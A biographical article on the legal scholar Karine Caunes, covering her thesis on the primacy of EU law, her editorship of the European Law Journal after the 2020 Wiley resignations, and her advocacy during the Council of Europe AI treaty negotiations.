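# Karine Caunes: from European Union law scholarship to AI policy advocacy

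## Legal training and the thesis on the primacy of EU law, to 2020

Karine Caunes is a French lawyer and legal scholar who works on European Union law and the governance of artificial intelligence. According to an undated speaker's page, CPDP's *Karine Caunes*, she is editor-in-chief of the European Law Journal and executive director of the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism (Digihumanism). She has also been global program director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington. Her earlier doctoral work dealt with a long-running dispute between European and national judges over whose law takes precedence.

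### Two organisations, two courts

Her career has involved two European organisations that outsiders often confuse. The European Union makes laws that bind its member states. Its court, the Court of Justice, sits in Luxembourg, and its rights text is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is a separate human rights organisation of 46 states. It works largely through treaties that states choose to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights, also in Strasbourg, hears complaints under it. Every EU state belongs to the Council of Europe, but many of its members are outside the EU.

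Caunes's doctoral thesis, *Le principe de primauté du droit de l'Union européenne* (2009), cites a 2007 judgment in which the Italian Constitutional Court held that EU law applies directly in Italy but the European Convention on Human Rights does not. An Italian judge can therefore apply a directly applicable EU rule over a conflicting Italian statute without waiting for parliament to act, but cannot do the same with a Convention rule.

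### The problem the thesis set out to solve

Primacy is the principle that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. The Court of Justice established it in 1964 in *Costa v ENEL*, a case about Italy's nationalisation of its electricity industry. The law professor Ziller (2021) traces it to the old rule that states must honour their treaties, and takes it to cover the EU treaties, the Charter and all other EU law, including the Court's own judgments. Primacy entered the treaties only in 2009, through a declaration attached to the Treaty of Lisbon (Omnes, *La primauté du droit de l'Union européenne*, 2021). Caunes finished her thesis in May of that year, before the treaty took effect, so she was writing about a rule that judges had made and other judges had accepted on their own terms.

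Caunes's broader question was what the EU is in law. She identified two camps and thought both were mistaken. The first argues that because the EU lacks some features of a state, it must be an international organisation. She replied that when a new object fits none of the existing categories, the categories are at fault. The second looks for something specifically European, usually by separating the word "constitution" from the state. She objected that these writers mix describing the EU with prescribing what it should become, and that most of them implicitly place EU law above national law.

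She proposed to start from the case law. Courts disagree on whether EU law is supreme without exception or only as far as the national constitution allows, and each position implies a different answer to who is sovereign. The nature of the EU thus depends on how one reconciles these readings of primacy.

Caunes (2009) defended the thesis at the European University Institute in Florence on 15 June 2009, and it refers to work by three of its four examiners. The Institute lists the examining board as Neil Walker, her supervisor; Michel Troper of the University of Paris X-Nanterre, the external co-supervisor; Loïc Azoulai of the University of Paris II; and Bruno De Witte of the Institute itself. Troper had co-written a constitutional law textbook that classes the EU as still an international organisation, and Caunes cites it as one of the clearest examples of the reasoning she rejects. De Witte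 (1983), in *Retour à Costa*, had analysed primacy in the light of international law, and Caunes lists the 1984 journal article of the same name among the works that take this approach. Of the pluralist theories, she considers Walker's the closest to her own.

### Three positions in the case law

A legal system's *ground of validity* is whatever makes its rules law, which for a state is normally the constitution. Caunes calls a system sovereign (her technical phrase is "primary autonomy") when it has its own ground of validity and its own rule for dealing with other systems.

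Caunes reads the Court of Justice as monist, meaning that it treats EU and national law as one hierarchy with EU law at the top. On this view, EU law has absolute primacy, even over national constitutions. Taken literally, this position makes the EU a state and its members subordinate parts of it.

France is her model of national monism. French courts also see a single hierarchy, but with the French constitution at the top. EU rules are valid in France because a higher French rule admits them, so they have primacy only as far as that rule allows.

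Italy is her model of dualism, in which EU and national law are separate systems. Article 11 of the Italian constitution allows limits on sovereignty for the sake of peace and justice between nations, and the Constitutional Court reads it as permission for EU rules to apply in Italy without ever becoming Italian law. Primacy determines only which rule the judge applies.

### One Italian dispute under each view

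Following a case through the three labels shows how they differ, which can be hard to see from the names alone. The best example in the thesis is the long exchange between the European Court of Justice and the Italian Constitutional Court over *Simmenthal*.

In March 1964, a few months before the Court of Justice ruled in *Costa*, the Italian Constitutional Court decided in the same dispute that a later Italian statute prevails over the European treaty. An ordinary statute had brought the treaty into force in Italy, and a newer statute prevails over an older one. In 1973, in *Frontini*, the Constitutional Court accepted that European regulations prevail even over later statutes. But in 1975 it added the condition that an ordinary judge who found a conflict with a later statute could not ignore the statute and had to refer the question to the Constitutional Court.

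Simmenthal, a beef importer, was trying to recover the fees it had paid for health inspections at the border. In 1977 the judge in the town of Susa asked the Court of Justice whether Italian judges had to wait for the Constitutional Court to strike down a statute that conflicted with European law. The Court of Justice answered on 9 March 1978 that every national judge must set aside a conflicting statute immediately, whether it is older or newer than the European rule. Caunes sums up the effect on the Constitutional Court's careful construction as "et patatras!", roughly "and down it all came". The Constitutional Court did not respond until June 1984, when in *Granital* it allowed ordinary judges to set such statutes aside themselves, without accepting the Court of Justice's reasons.

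In the Court of Justice's view, the statute and the European rule belong to one system, and the European rule ranks higher. A later statute that contradicts the European rule cannot be validly adopted, and waiting for a constitutional ruling denies European law its effect in the meantime.

On the Italian view, the statute is valid but does not apply to matters that the constitution has opened to European law, so there is no conflict for the Constitutional Court to resolve. In 1991 the court adopted the term "non-application" for this, because "disapplication" suggests a defect in the statute. The court reached this position by extending its existing view that the two legal systems are separate, and the referrals to it that it had been defending became unnecessary.

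A French judge hearing the same importer's case would also set the statute aside, because Article 55 of the French constitution ranks treaties above statutes. Omnes writes that the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, accepted primacy in 1975 and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, in 1989. The second date is five years after *Granital*, so monism does not seem to have made France quicker to accept primacy than dualist Italy.

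The importer wins under all three views, and Caunes calls the French and Italian results extraordinarily similar. They differ from Luxembourg's when a European rule conflicts with a constitution. Since 1965 the Italian court has reserved the power to refuse effect to European rules that violate the constitution's fundamental principles or inalienable human rights, reserves that scholars call "counter-limits". In *Fragd* in 1989, the state's lawyers argued that these had become purely theoretical, and the court replied that what is extremely improbable is still possible. Caunes reads the judgment as confining the reserve to specifically Italian principles and rights, but even this is incompatible with absolute primacy.

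### A third legal system

Caunes begins her own answer by treating the Court of Justice's claim that EU law is supreme, and the Italian court's claim that the systems are separate, as part of each court's own discourse rather than as reports on a legal reality outside it. A judge holds power under one legal order and can see foreign rules only through the rules of that order. A scholar belongs to none of these orders and so does not have to pick one.

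From that viewpoint, the conflicting courts all treat their own legal order as the source of all law. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had argued that one must choose either national or international law as the frame of reference, and that legal science cannot make the choice. Caunes agrees that legal science cannot choose, but she drops Kelsen's assumption that law must form a single system. This leaves several sovereign systems, none above the others. Her best evidence is the 2008 *Kadi* judgment, in which the Court of Justice treated UN law much as national courts treat EU law, by refusing to let obligations under the United Nations Charter override the EU's own fundamental rights.

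Caunes grants that the sovereign legal systems of the EU and its member states could be seen as separate, like national and international law, but thinks this view misses how far they have grown together. National officials sit on committees that oversee the European Commission's executive measures, national parliaments take part in EU lawmaking, and the treaties divide powers between the two levels in one integrated scheme. She adds that 60 to 80 per cent of national laws are European in origin, but cites no source for this figure. She rejects the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick's suggestion that both systems might stand under international law, because neither the EU nor its members regard themselves as subordinate to it.

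Her solution reverses MacCormick's arrangement. In her version of legal pluralism, C is a common system that draws its validity from both A and B. She calls B the EU *stricto sensu* (in the narrow sense) and C the EU *largo sensu* (in the broad sense). Most treaty rules belong to the narrow EU. A few belong to the broad EU, chiefly those on the relationship between the Union and its members. Her example is the article that sorts powers into exclusive, shared and supporting.

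On Caunes's account, both courts were right in *Simmenthal*, because the Court of Justice's rule of hierarchy and the Italian Constitutional Court's rule of non-application are two meanings of one principle, each correct in its own legal order. The Susa judge's question, the Court of Justice's answer and the Constitutional Court's adjustment six years later are an example of the dialogue through which, she argues, courts negotiate the constitutional identity of the broader EU. She writes in the English abstract that "the mystery of the legal nature of the European Union is thus solved."

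### Who decides when the courts disagree?

If the Italian Constitutional Court ever invoked a counter-limit, the Court of Justice would tell the judge in Susa to apply the European rule, and the Constitutional Court would forbid it. Knowing that both courts belong to a common system with several grounds of validity would not help the judge decide which one to obey.

Caunes offers no rule for deciding which court prevails when EU and national courts conflict, because any rule that names a final judge places one legal system above the others and ends the pluralism. Her aim was also to describe the relationship between the systems, rather than to tell courts how to manage it. Miguel Poiares Maduro, a leading theorist of constitutional pluralism, had proposed that national courts justify their decisions on EU law in terms that courts anywhere in the Union could adopt. She replies that national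 courts would then be free to disagree with the Court of Justice only as long as they agreed with it. She makes much the same criticism of Mattias Kumm, who specified what each set of courts ought to do, and of Ingolf Pernice, who described a multilevel constitution and then told the House of Lords that EU primacy was absolute.

Caunes's theory describes the period from 1964 to 1984 well. Neither court settled the dispute in those years. The Italian Constitutional Court changed its procedure but kept its premises, and the Court of Justice got the outcome it wanted without getting its theory accepted. They could coexist because their different reasoning led to the same practical result, but in a counter-limits case it would not. Her claim that the rival readings are complementary is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on every court involved asserting the sovereignty of its own legal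 order. Such claims can still conflict, as they do when two people each claim to own the same house. In her general conclusion, Caunes hoped the theory would help practitioners resolve their daily problems more satisfactorily, but it gives them nothing to apply when the two legal orders directly conflict.

Such collisions have since become more likely. Omnes finds that states are again more often reluctant to let EU law override their constitutions, and Vieilledent (2022), in *La primauté du droit européen contre la souveraineté des États, vraiment ?*, reports that some national courts have contested primacy in the name of sovereignty. These disputes are to be expected under Caunes's theory, in which the disagreement is a permanent feature of the system.

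### Fellowships, teaching and professional training

According to the acknowledgements in her thesis, before May 2009 Caunes took a postgraduate degree at the European Academy of Legal Theory, taught law at Paris X in a temporary post, and was a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School, where George Bermann and Jeremy Waldron sponsored her stay. She credits Columbia with showing her the importance of a strategic approach to law, and she then wrote a chapter on the Court of Justice's "argumentative strategy". In 2007 she published an article in the *Revue trimestrielle de droit européen* on "comitology", the system of committees through which national officials supervise the Commission. In the thesis, she uses comitology as evidence of how closely the national and EU levels interlock.

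An undated biography, RegHorizon's *Karine Caunes*, lists Caunes as a Jean Monnet Research Fellow at New York University's Center for International and Regional Economic Law & Justice. Her thesis does not mention the fellowship, which suggests but does not prove that the fellowship came later. The biography also describes her as Senior Lawyer and Course Director for European public law at the Academy of European Law, a training body for legal practitioners. Because it names her as editor of the European Law Journal, it must date from 2020 or later, and she apparently still held the Academy post when it appeared. The dates she started and left that post are undocumented.

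According to RegHorizon, besides Paris X she taught at Sciences Po Paris and Lyon III in France, and abroad at the European Inter-University Centre for Human Rights and Democratisation in Venice, Central European University in Budapest, the University of Ljubljana, IE Law School in Madrid and the Católica Global School of Law in Lisbon. RegHorizon gives no dates. CAIDP's *Karine Caunes*, also undated, lists the subjects of her teaching and professional training as AI law and policy, and EU law, including data protection, fundamental rights, disability, asylum and migration. The European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA) also mentions courses in EU law and data protection in its *Karine Caunes*. RegHorizon and CAIDP both mention EU-funded and nationally funded research projects but name none.

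The thesis stayed offline for more than a decade. The European University Institute released it online on 10 February 2020, the year Caunes took over the European Law Journal.

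## The European Law Journal after the 2020 resignations

On 31 January 2020, the European Law Journal's two editors-in-chief, the eight members of its Board of Editors and the ten members of its Advisory Board all resigned. The journal, owned by the American academic publisher Wiley, had published scholarship on EU law for 25 years. By November, Caunes was setting its editorial line.

### The dispute with Wiley

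The dispute was over who chooses a journal's editors. The departing editors-in-chief were Joana Mendes, a law professor in Luxembourg, and Harm Schepel, who taught at Kent. In *What a Journal Makes* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), they write that Wiley tried to appoint new editors-in-chief in 2018 without consulting either board. The candidates withdrew and the boards resigned in protest. Wiley then accepted a compromise in which a committee of board representatives would run an open competition, and both the committee and Wiley had to approve the appointment.

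Mendes and Schepel took up their posts with the board's approval, and the boards understood that future appointments would work the same way. When Wiley presented a new contract, the boards asked it to include this procedure. According to *Wiley and the European Law Journal* (de Búrca and Weiler, 2020), Wiley had already rejected a broader compromise outright and insisted that it could hire and fire editors as it wished. The boards then insisted only on mutual consent for appointments, which Wiley also refused. Gráinne de Búrca and Joseph Weiler edited another law journal, but they wrote as insiders because they also sat on the Advisory Board that resigned.

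Mendes and Schepel concede that Wiley, as the title's owner, acted within its legal rights, but they object that academics create nearly everything of value in a journal. Authors and reviewers work for free, and university libraries have little choice but to buy the journal in a package with others. De Búrca and Weiler put the journal's annual revenue at hundreds of thousands of euros and write that Wiley itself valued the journal in the millions. The departing editors wanted editors to answer to a board of scholars instead of working as the publisher's paid contractors. They did not object to the people Wiley had picked in 2018, whom Schepel called "wonderful" in Times Higher Education's *Mass resignations at Wiley journal over academic independence* (2020).

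Wiley's spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that the company was "saddened" and was consulting independent academic advisers in its search for a new editorial team, which would have the authority to set editorial policy and appoint a new board. The editors would have considerable freedom once appointed, but Wiley would still choose them. Having the editors appoint the board also reversed the order the old boards wanted, and it would leave the new board in a weak position to hold the editors to account.

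Other legal scholars mostly took the boards' side in public. Editors of five law journals, among them the European Law Review and the German Law Journal, posted messages of support under the Verfassungsblog statement. *In Defense of Academic Freedom and Autonomy* (Arcuri, 2020), an open letter, went further and asked colleagues not to submit papers to, review for or otherwise cooperate with a commercial publisher that disregards academic values. De Búrca and Weiler believed a walkout on this scale was unprecedented, but Retraction Watch, a website that follows trouble at academic journals, pointed to several earlier ones, including one in 2018, when most of the board of another Wiley title, *Diversity & Distributions*, left.

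Three of the four members of Caunes's thesis examining board had publicly sided against Wiley before she took the post. Neil Walker, who had also supervised the thesis, and Bruno De Witte resigned from the Advisory Board, and Loïc Azoulai signed the open letter.

### European Law Open

The departing editors promised a new journal, and in 2022 they launched European Law Open with Cambridge University Press. Nine of its sixteen founding editors came from the old journal: Mendes, Schepel and seven of the eight members of the former Board of Editors. Ashiagbor, Bartl, Caruso and colleagues (2022) explain in *Introducing European Law Open* that their contract with Cambridge requires mutual consent on the appointment of editors, a clause Wiley had refused.

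The new journal is free to readers and to authors, and the editors do not know which authors have an institution paying on their behalf. They invite very long articles because they suspect that the usual limit of 8,000 to 10,000 words discourages ambitious work. They also acknowledge that a new journal is at a disadvantage because it has no impact factor, the citation score that universities use to rank publications. Publishing without one is riskiest for young scholars on short contracts. Wiley kept the old journal's score along with its name, which gave its next editor a considerable advantage in attracting authors.

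Both journals are now presented as continuing the one that existed before the resignations. Perju (2022), in *Editorial*, calls the European Law Journal "our predecessor journal", and the original still appears under its old name and subtitle, *Review of European Law in Context*.

### How Caunes became editor

In early February 2020, Practice Source's *Academics resign en masse from European Law Journal* directed readers to Wiley's site, where the company was still looking for a new editor. Caunes's first editorial appeared on 27 November, so Wiley must have appointed her between those dates. The exact day is undocumented, as are the names of the advisers Wiley consulted and any rival candidates.

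The harshest published remarks about taking the job predate Caunes's appointment and do not name her. On 5 February, de Búrca and Weiler wrote that they wanted to believe no self-respecting scholar would let themselves be used by Wiley to defeat the boards' stand. Mendes and Schepel predicted "new contractors, new service providers".

In her first editorial, Caunes thanks Azoulai first, as one of those people who give "disinterested but always thoughtful" advice. This suggests that the two were still in contact after he signed the open letter, but she does not say what he advised, so it does not prove that he approved of her taking the post. Other signatories later wrote for the journal, including the law professors Mark Dawson and Damian Chalmers and the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis, all in 2022. The letter had set no end date, but by then some signatories evidently no longer felt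 bound by it.

### The first editorial

In *What the European Law Journal stands for*, Caunes (2020) announced a "renewal" of the editorial line. She began by criticising two kinds of legal scholarship. Doctrinal work analyses rules and judgments on their own terms, which she thought left much of EU law unexamined. Law in context, the approach in the journal's subtitle, studies law together with its political, economic and social setting. She thought this approach had become mainstream by 2020 and needed questioning too.

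She grants that reading EU law through economics, history or philosophy enriches it, but argues that the context that ultimately matters is the connection between law and life. Law organises how people deal with one another and reflects what they value and the meaning they give their lives. In her view, scholars who forget this become isolated, and law disconnected from life loses its legitimacy and effect.

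Ciara Smyth's 2023 article in the journal gives this abstract argument some substance. It concerns children under the Dublin Regulation, which determines which EU state must handle an asylum claim. A doctrinal scholar would ask what the regulation permits, and a contextual scholar might ask why governments agreed to it. Under Caunes's programme, scholars should also ask what happens to a child sent from one state to another and how the law could treat that child better.

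Critical scholars often take a legal doctrine apart to expose the assumptions behind it. Caunes wants to keep their questioning spirit, but she thinks they should then rebuild what they have taken apart. She cites the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who urged critics to attend more to "matters of concern" than to "matters of fact". Her own, more practical reason is that lawyers, whatever career they choose, are supposed to find legal answers to real problems.

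She then applies this to the EU, which she says faces a choice to "do or die". Scholars could keep writing "the most beautiful swan songs about European disintegration", or they could help to craft European integration anew. She argues that keeping a critical distance does not make them neutral, because their work still influences what they study. In her view, scholars who stay out of the debate concede ground to Eurosceptics and to people who have lost heart. Integration through law is "neither an end in itself nor a panacea", she writes, but it is among the best means of securing a liberal and sustainable way of life.

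Caunes is probably right that legal scholars influence EU law, since judges and officials read them, but this does not mean that a journal should take a side. An editor who wants integration to succeed may find it harder to publish an author who concludes that it should not succeed. In her thesis, Caunes had also criticized other scholars for mixing descriptions of the EU with prescriptions for it, and she was now asking contributors to do something close to that.

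In practice she published severe critics of the Union. Chalmers wrote in 2022 that a "style of governance" biased against redistribution blights the Union, and proposed a new principle of democratic authority to correct it. His article fits her formula of criticism followed by reconstruction almost exactly. It is harder to tell whether the journal would as readily publish someone who wanted to dismantle the Union.

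At the end of the programme, Caunes proposes widening the journal's scope by looking beyond Europe, taking up current problems, and bringing in other disciplines and professions. The current problems she lists include the digital revolution, climate change and migration, but she does not single out AI.

### How far the programme departed from the old one

Mendes and Schepel had described the journal as a home for theoretical and critical work, exchange between disciplines and a variety of methods. Caunes kept most of this but committed the journal to European integration, whereas her predecessors had not attached a political goal to these approaches. Two years later, the founders of European Law Open moved in the opposite direction. Ashiagbor and colleagues call their journal "teleologically open", meaning that it does not treat EU law as merely an instrument of integration.

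The two sides differ more sharply over Europe's crises. Mendes and Schepel were proud that the journal had exposed the gravity of "crisis law". Caunes writes of scholars who explain the crises "with exquisite sophistication" while the European ship is sinking. She names nobody, but her description resembles what her predecessors had presented as an achievement. Both camps agree that contextual scholarship has become the norm, and European Law Open's founders joke that old-fashioned doctrinal work would now be the really daring choice.

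Caunes mentions neither Wiley nor the resignations when she sets out the editorial line. She comes closest when she describes the renewal as an "existential questioning" of EU law, legal scholarship and the journal itself. The editorial also includes a call for members of a new Scientific Committee, in keeping with Wiley's promise that the incoming team would appoint its own board.

### "#IAmPetra" and the rule of law

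The clearest test of her programme was a special issue on the rule of law, the requirement that public power be exercised under law and be subject to independent courts. The cover date is January–May 2021, but the issue came out more than a year later. In the editorial, *#IAmPetra*, Caunes (2021) cites a blog post of 23 July 2022, so she cannot have finished it before then. X-MOL, an index of academic articles, lists many of the contributions between April and July 2022 and an issue notice on 6 September, which is probably when the complete issue appeared.

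Petra Bárd is a Hungarian specialist in EU constitutional law who spent some twenty years at Central European University, where Caunes has also taught. She and her colleague Dimitry Kochenov wrote a *billet* for the journal, a new type of opinion piece in which Caunes gave authors a free hand, subject to the usual peer review. *War as a pretext to wave the rule of law goodbye?*, published online in June 2022, argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given the EU an excuse to stop confronting member governments that violate its values. It named Hungary and Poland, and cited research that had reclassified Hungary from an electoral democracy to an "electoral autocracy" between 2010 and 2020. It also criticised the EU, describing its response to these governments as mostly "eye-rolling and eyebrow-raising".

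As the editorial was going into production, a Hungarian outlet used the piece to attack Bárd. Caunes, who does not name the outlet, reports that a wave of hateful and misogynist online comments followed, along with death threats, and that other researchers began to censor themselves. Bárd later said in Radboud University's *Interview Petra Bárd* that academics in Hungary must be careful what they say, "otherwise the government will come after you". In September 2022 she also took up a chair at Radboud, in the Dutch city of Nijmegen.

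Caunes asked scholars to "stand united in solidarity" with people who speak up for the values listed in Article 2 of the EU treaty, which include democracy and the rule of law. She closed, on the journal's behalf, with "#IAmPetra". She also presented the attack as evidence for her view that when a government weakens the courts, the damage spreads to free expression and academic independence, and reaches particular people. The departing editors had also been defending academic independence, but against a publisher.

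The rest of the editorial is more theoretical. Some scholars hold a "thick" conception of the rule of law, in which a legal system must rest on substantive values such as those in Article 2. Others hold a "thin" one, in which law is a hierarchy of rules, each drawing its validity from a higher rule. Caunes repeats that law "is just a tool" and thinks aspiring autocrats can capture either conception. They can defeat the thick version by twisting the meaning of words like "democracy", and the thin one by taking over the hierarchy and running it for their own ends.

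She therefore adopts the definition of the Australian scholar Martin Krygier, for whom the rule of law means tempering power. This definition does not depend on a particular list of values or structure of rules, and focuses on whether anything actually restrains those in charge. Caunes likens the rule of law to a barometer of a democracy's health. The comparison also shows the definition's limits, since a barometer can only warn of a storm.

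Caunes had promised to open the journal to other professions, and the special issue did so. According to the European Law Journal's *Issue Information* (2021), the contributors included Robert Spano, then president of the European Court of Human Rights, and Aidan O'Neill, a barrister who had appeared in the main British court cases over Brexit. Christian D'Cunha described technology companies as "Tech Leviathans" whose power rivals that of states.

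### Data, platforms and AI

The journal covered digital subjects from Caunes's first issue. That issue was labelled March 2020 but included an article on *Schrems II*, according to the contents list at vLex (2020). In that July 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. In 2022 the journal published an article by Dawson on how to hold private companies accountable for their decisions online, and a co-authored article on the legal limits of mass data retention.

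Such articles became more frequent from the summer of 2023. X-MOL lists articles on data sharing, on the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and on "dark patterns", which are interface designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Two articles dealt with a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, which EU states screen for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In one of them, Douwe Korff argued that the Court of Justice had ignored the base-rate fallacy, and he called its silence on this "a lethal defect". The fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. If one passenger in a million is a terrorist and the system wrongly flags one innocent passenger in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand innocent people for every terrorist.

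The journal published much less on AI itself. Among the articles X-MOL lists from February 2022 to April 2024, only *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of 'Artificial Intelligence'*, from October 2023, mentions AI in its title. In it, the Transatlantic Reflection Group, made up of European and American experts, demanded effective and legitimate enforcement of the laws that apply to AI systems. The journal gave much more space to EU criminal law and climate litigation in the same period.

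RegHorizon's biography of Caunes lists the editorship alongside her post at CAIDP, so she was editing the journal while working on AI policy. Neither that biography nor her CPDP speaker page is dated, so it is unclear whether she still edits the journal in 2026.

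## Work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Council of Europe AI treaty

Alongside the journal, Caunes worked for CAIDP. Marc Rotenberg, a specialist in data protection and open government, founded the organisation and was still its executive director in autumn 2025, according to CAIDP's *FALL 2025 Research Group*. Much of its work consists of complaints, statements and testimony to governments and regulators. In March 2023 CAIDP asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and called for a halt to new GPT models until guardrails were in place. That month Merve Hickok, Rotenberg's colleague, was due to testify on AI policy before a committee of the US House of Representatives.

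The date Caunes joined CAIDP is undocumented. She took over the European Law Journal in 2020, and Rotenberg wrote an article on the *Schrems II* judgment for it that September, so they may have met through the journal. Her earliest known dated work for CAIDP is an article she wrote with Rotenberg and Hickok, dated 24 January 2023. By the end of that year CAIDP was calling her its global program director.

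According to CAIDP's undated biography of her, she also sat on its board, headed its Global Academic Network and ran the AI and Democratic Values Index, which assesses the public policies of 80 countries, 24 of them European. Nearly all European states belong to the Council of Europe, so CAIDP was assessing many of the governments it was lobbying over the AI treaty. As an advocacy group, it also has firm views on what good AI policy is, so the Index is not the work of a neutral observer.

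### A treaty of principles

The Council of Europe began work on an AI treaty in 2019, when its Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, set up a group to study whether one was feasible. In December 2020 the group proposed a framework convention. This kind of treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention imposes more specific duties and gives people rights directly. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the group reasoned that detailed rules for AI could be premature, that governments would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

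Civil society groups later complained that the treaty was vague. Some of that vagueness was deliberate. In June 2022, before serious negotiations had started, the ministers' deputies asked for a text focused on "general common principles" that countries outside Europe could join.

The Committee on AI wrote the text at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the committee brought together the 46 member states, observer states such as the United States and Japan, international organisations, companies and civil society groups. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews, mostly with people involved in the talks, reports that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the early talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November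 2022. The EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted it.

### What a "lead-negotiator" could do

CAIDP's biography describes Caunes as its "lead-negotiator" in these talks, but she represented an observer organisation, and only the 46 member states could vote. Observers could send written comments and speak at meetings of the full committee.

Like CAIDP, the United States had no vote, but Hoxtell finds that it and the Commission dominated the negotiations. The United States could threaten to stay out of the treaty, which would have been much less important without it, and it had a seat in the smaller group that drafted the text. CAIDP could not make that threat because it could not sign the treaty, and from January 2023 it had no access to the drafting.

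The committee held its third plenary in Strasbourg from 11 to 13 January 2023 and decided to keep civil society out of the drafting group. On 17 January CAIDP objected in a joint statement with three other campaigning organisations, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials. They wrote that they had contributed "actively and constructively" for more than two years and would keep commenting on the drafts. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces the statement along with other documents from the talks.

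A week later Caunes, Hickok and Rotenberg published *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. A black box is a system whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and AI systems are often criticized for being black boxes. They called the decision "startling" because the Council of Europe had been a leading advocate of transparency in this field, and in 2020 its parliamentarians had called for the "democratic governance" of AI.

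Governments told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and allow franker discussion, and that negotiating positions had been leaking. Diplomats often negotiate treaties in private for such reasons. But the committee's terms of reference called for meaningful participation by civil society, and Hoxtell concludes that the exclusion went against them. The Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with Britain and the United States.

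The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry kept their places in the plenary, but they had little time to comment on each draft and could not easily consult their members because the drafting group's papers were confidential. Even the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, was excluded from the drafting. Its representative, the Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, attended plenaries on the same terms as the campaigners. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the drafting group settled some of the main compromises at the very end, leaving the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

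### National security

On 5 September 2023, before another drafting session, civil society organisations urged governments not to exempt national security from the treaty. They feared that authoritarian governments would exploit such an exemption. They proposed two alternatives, which CAIDP publicised. The treaty could omit any mention of national security, or it could allow states to restrict rights for national security if the restriction had a clear basis in law and was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

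The second option, making national security a ground for restricting rights, differs from an exemption because the treaty still applies. If an intelligence service used facial recognition to identify everyone at a demonstration, it would have to show that scanning the whole crowd was necessary. Under an exemption, the treaty would not require it to show this. The European Convention on Human Rights already treats national security as a ground for restricting rights.

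In a one-line news item from between the end of August and early December 2023, CAIDP reports that Caunes urged the Committee on AI to uphold the Council of Europe's mission and to promote fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law. The September appeal had also invoked that mission, but the news item does not mention national security.

The EU was the main obstacle to this demand. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. American officials wanted it included. According to Hoxtell, they reasoned that this would keep out countries such as China, which would be unwilling to accept the obligations. They eventually gave up because the EU and others could not change their position.

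### Private companies

The United States and the European Union switched roles in the dispute over covering companies. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms acting on their behalf. Congress had not agreed on a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to promise more. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state expressly opted out.

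A draft published in December 2023 still included an Option A, which covered both public and private bodies, alongside two weaker versions. On 23 January 2024, the day the committee's ninth plenary opened, CAIDP issued an "urgent action" asking for support for a citizens' declaration on the treaty. It cited a news report that the EU was preparing to resist an exemption for the private sector. The declaration is probably the open letter that CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* describes, which CAIDP sponsored and hundreds of AI experts signed. The letter urged negotiators not "to abdicate our rights."

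The argument for covering companies was that they build and run many of the AI systems that affect people's rights. Hoxtell cites "Caunes 2024" for a version of this argument, but the study's bibliography lists the source, a LinkedIn post, under "Caunes, Parrón" and dates it to 2023, so the wording may not be Caunes's own.

Other campaigners tried to address the American objection directly in a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should take an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. This proposal addressed the legal problem well but the political one less so, because the United States would have had to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks avoiding this embarrassment was part of the final text's appeal.

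The drafting group produced that text in the last days of the talks, in March 2024. Under Article 3, the treaty's principles apply in full to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For all other private activity, each state must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. It must also declare whether it will do so by applying the same principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". National security activities are exempt, "with the understanding" that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development.

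If a city housing office uses software to rank applicants, for example, the treaty's principles apply, even if a contractor runs the system. If a private landlord uses the same software, whether the principles apply depends on the country. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Neither country has ratified the treaty yet.

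CAIDP and its allies lost on both of their main demands, to a different opponent each time. However, Hoxtell credits civil society organisations as a group, though not Caunes individually, with two gains: the requirement to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the "understanding" attached to the national security exemption. The "understanding" is a modest gain, since international law binds states anyway.

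### The Assembly's opinion and Caunes's response

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has to give its opinion on a treaty before the ministers can adopt it. In April 2024, PACE unanimously welcomed the draft AI treaty but called its treatment of private companies "a significant loophole".

Its proposed amendments came close to what the campaigners wanted on national security. States could have restricted the treaty's application where necessary for national security or defence, but they would have lost the blanket exemptions. Other amendments would have protected whistleblowers, added a duty to preserve health and the environment, and required states to set up procedures for banning or limiting AI uses incompatible with human rights, whereas the draft only required them to "assess the need" for a ban.

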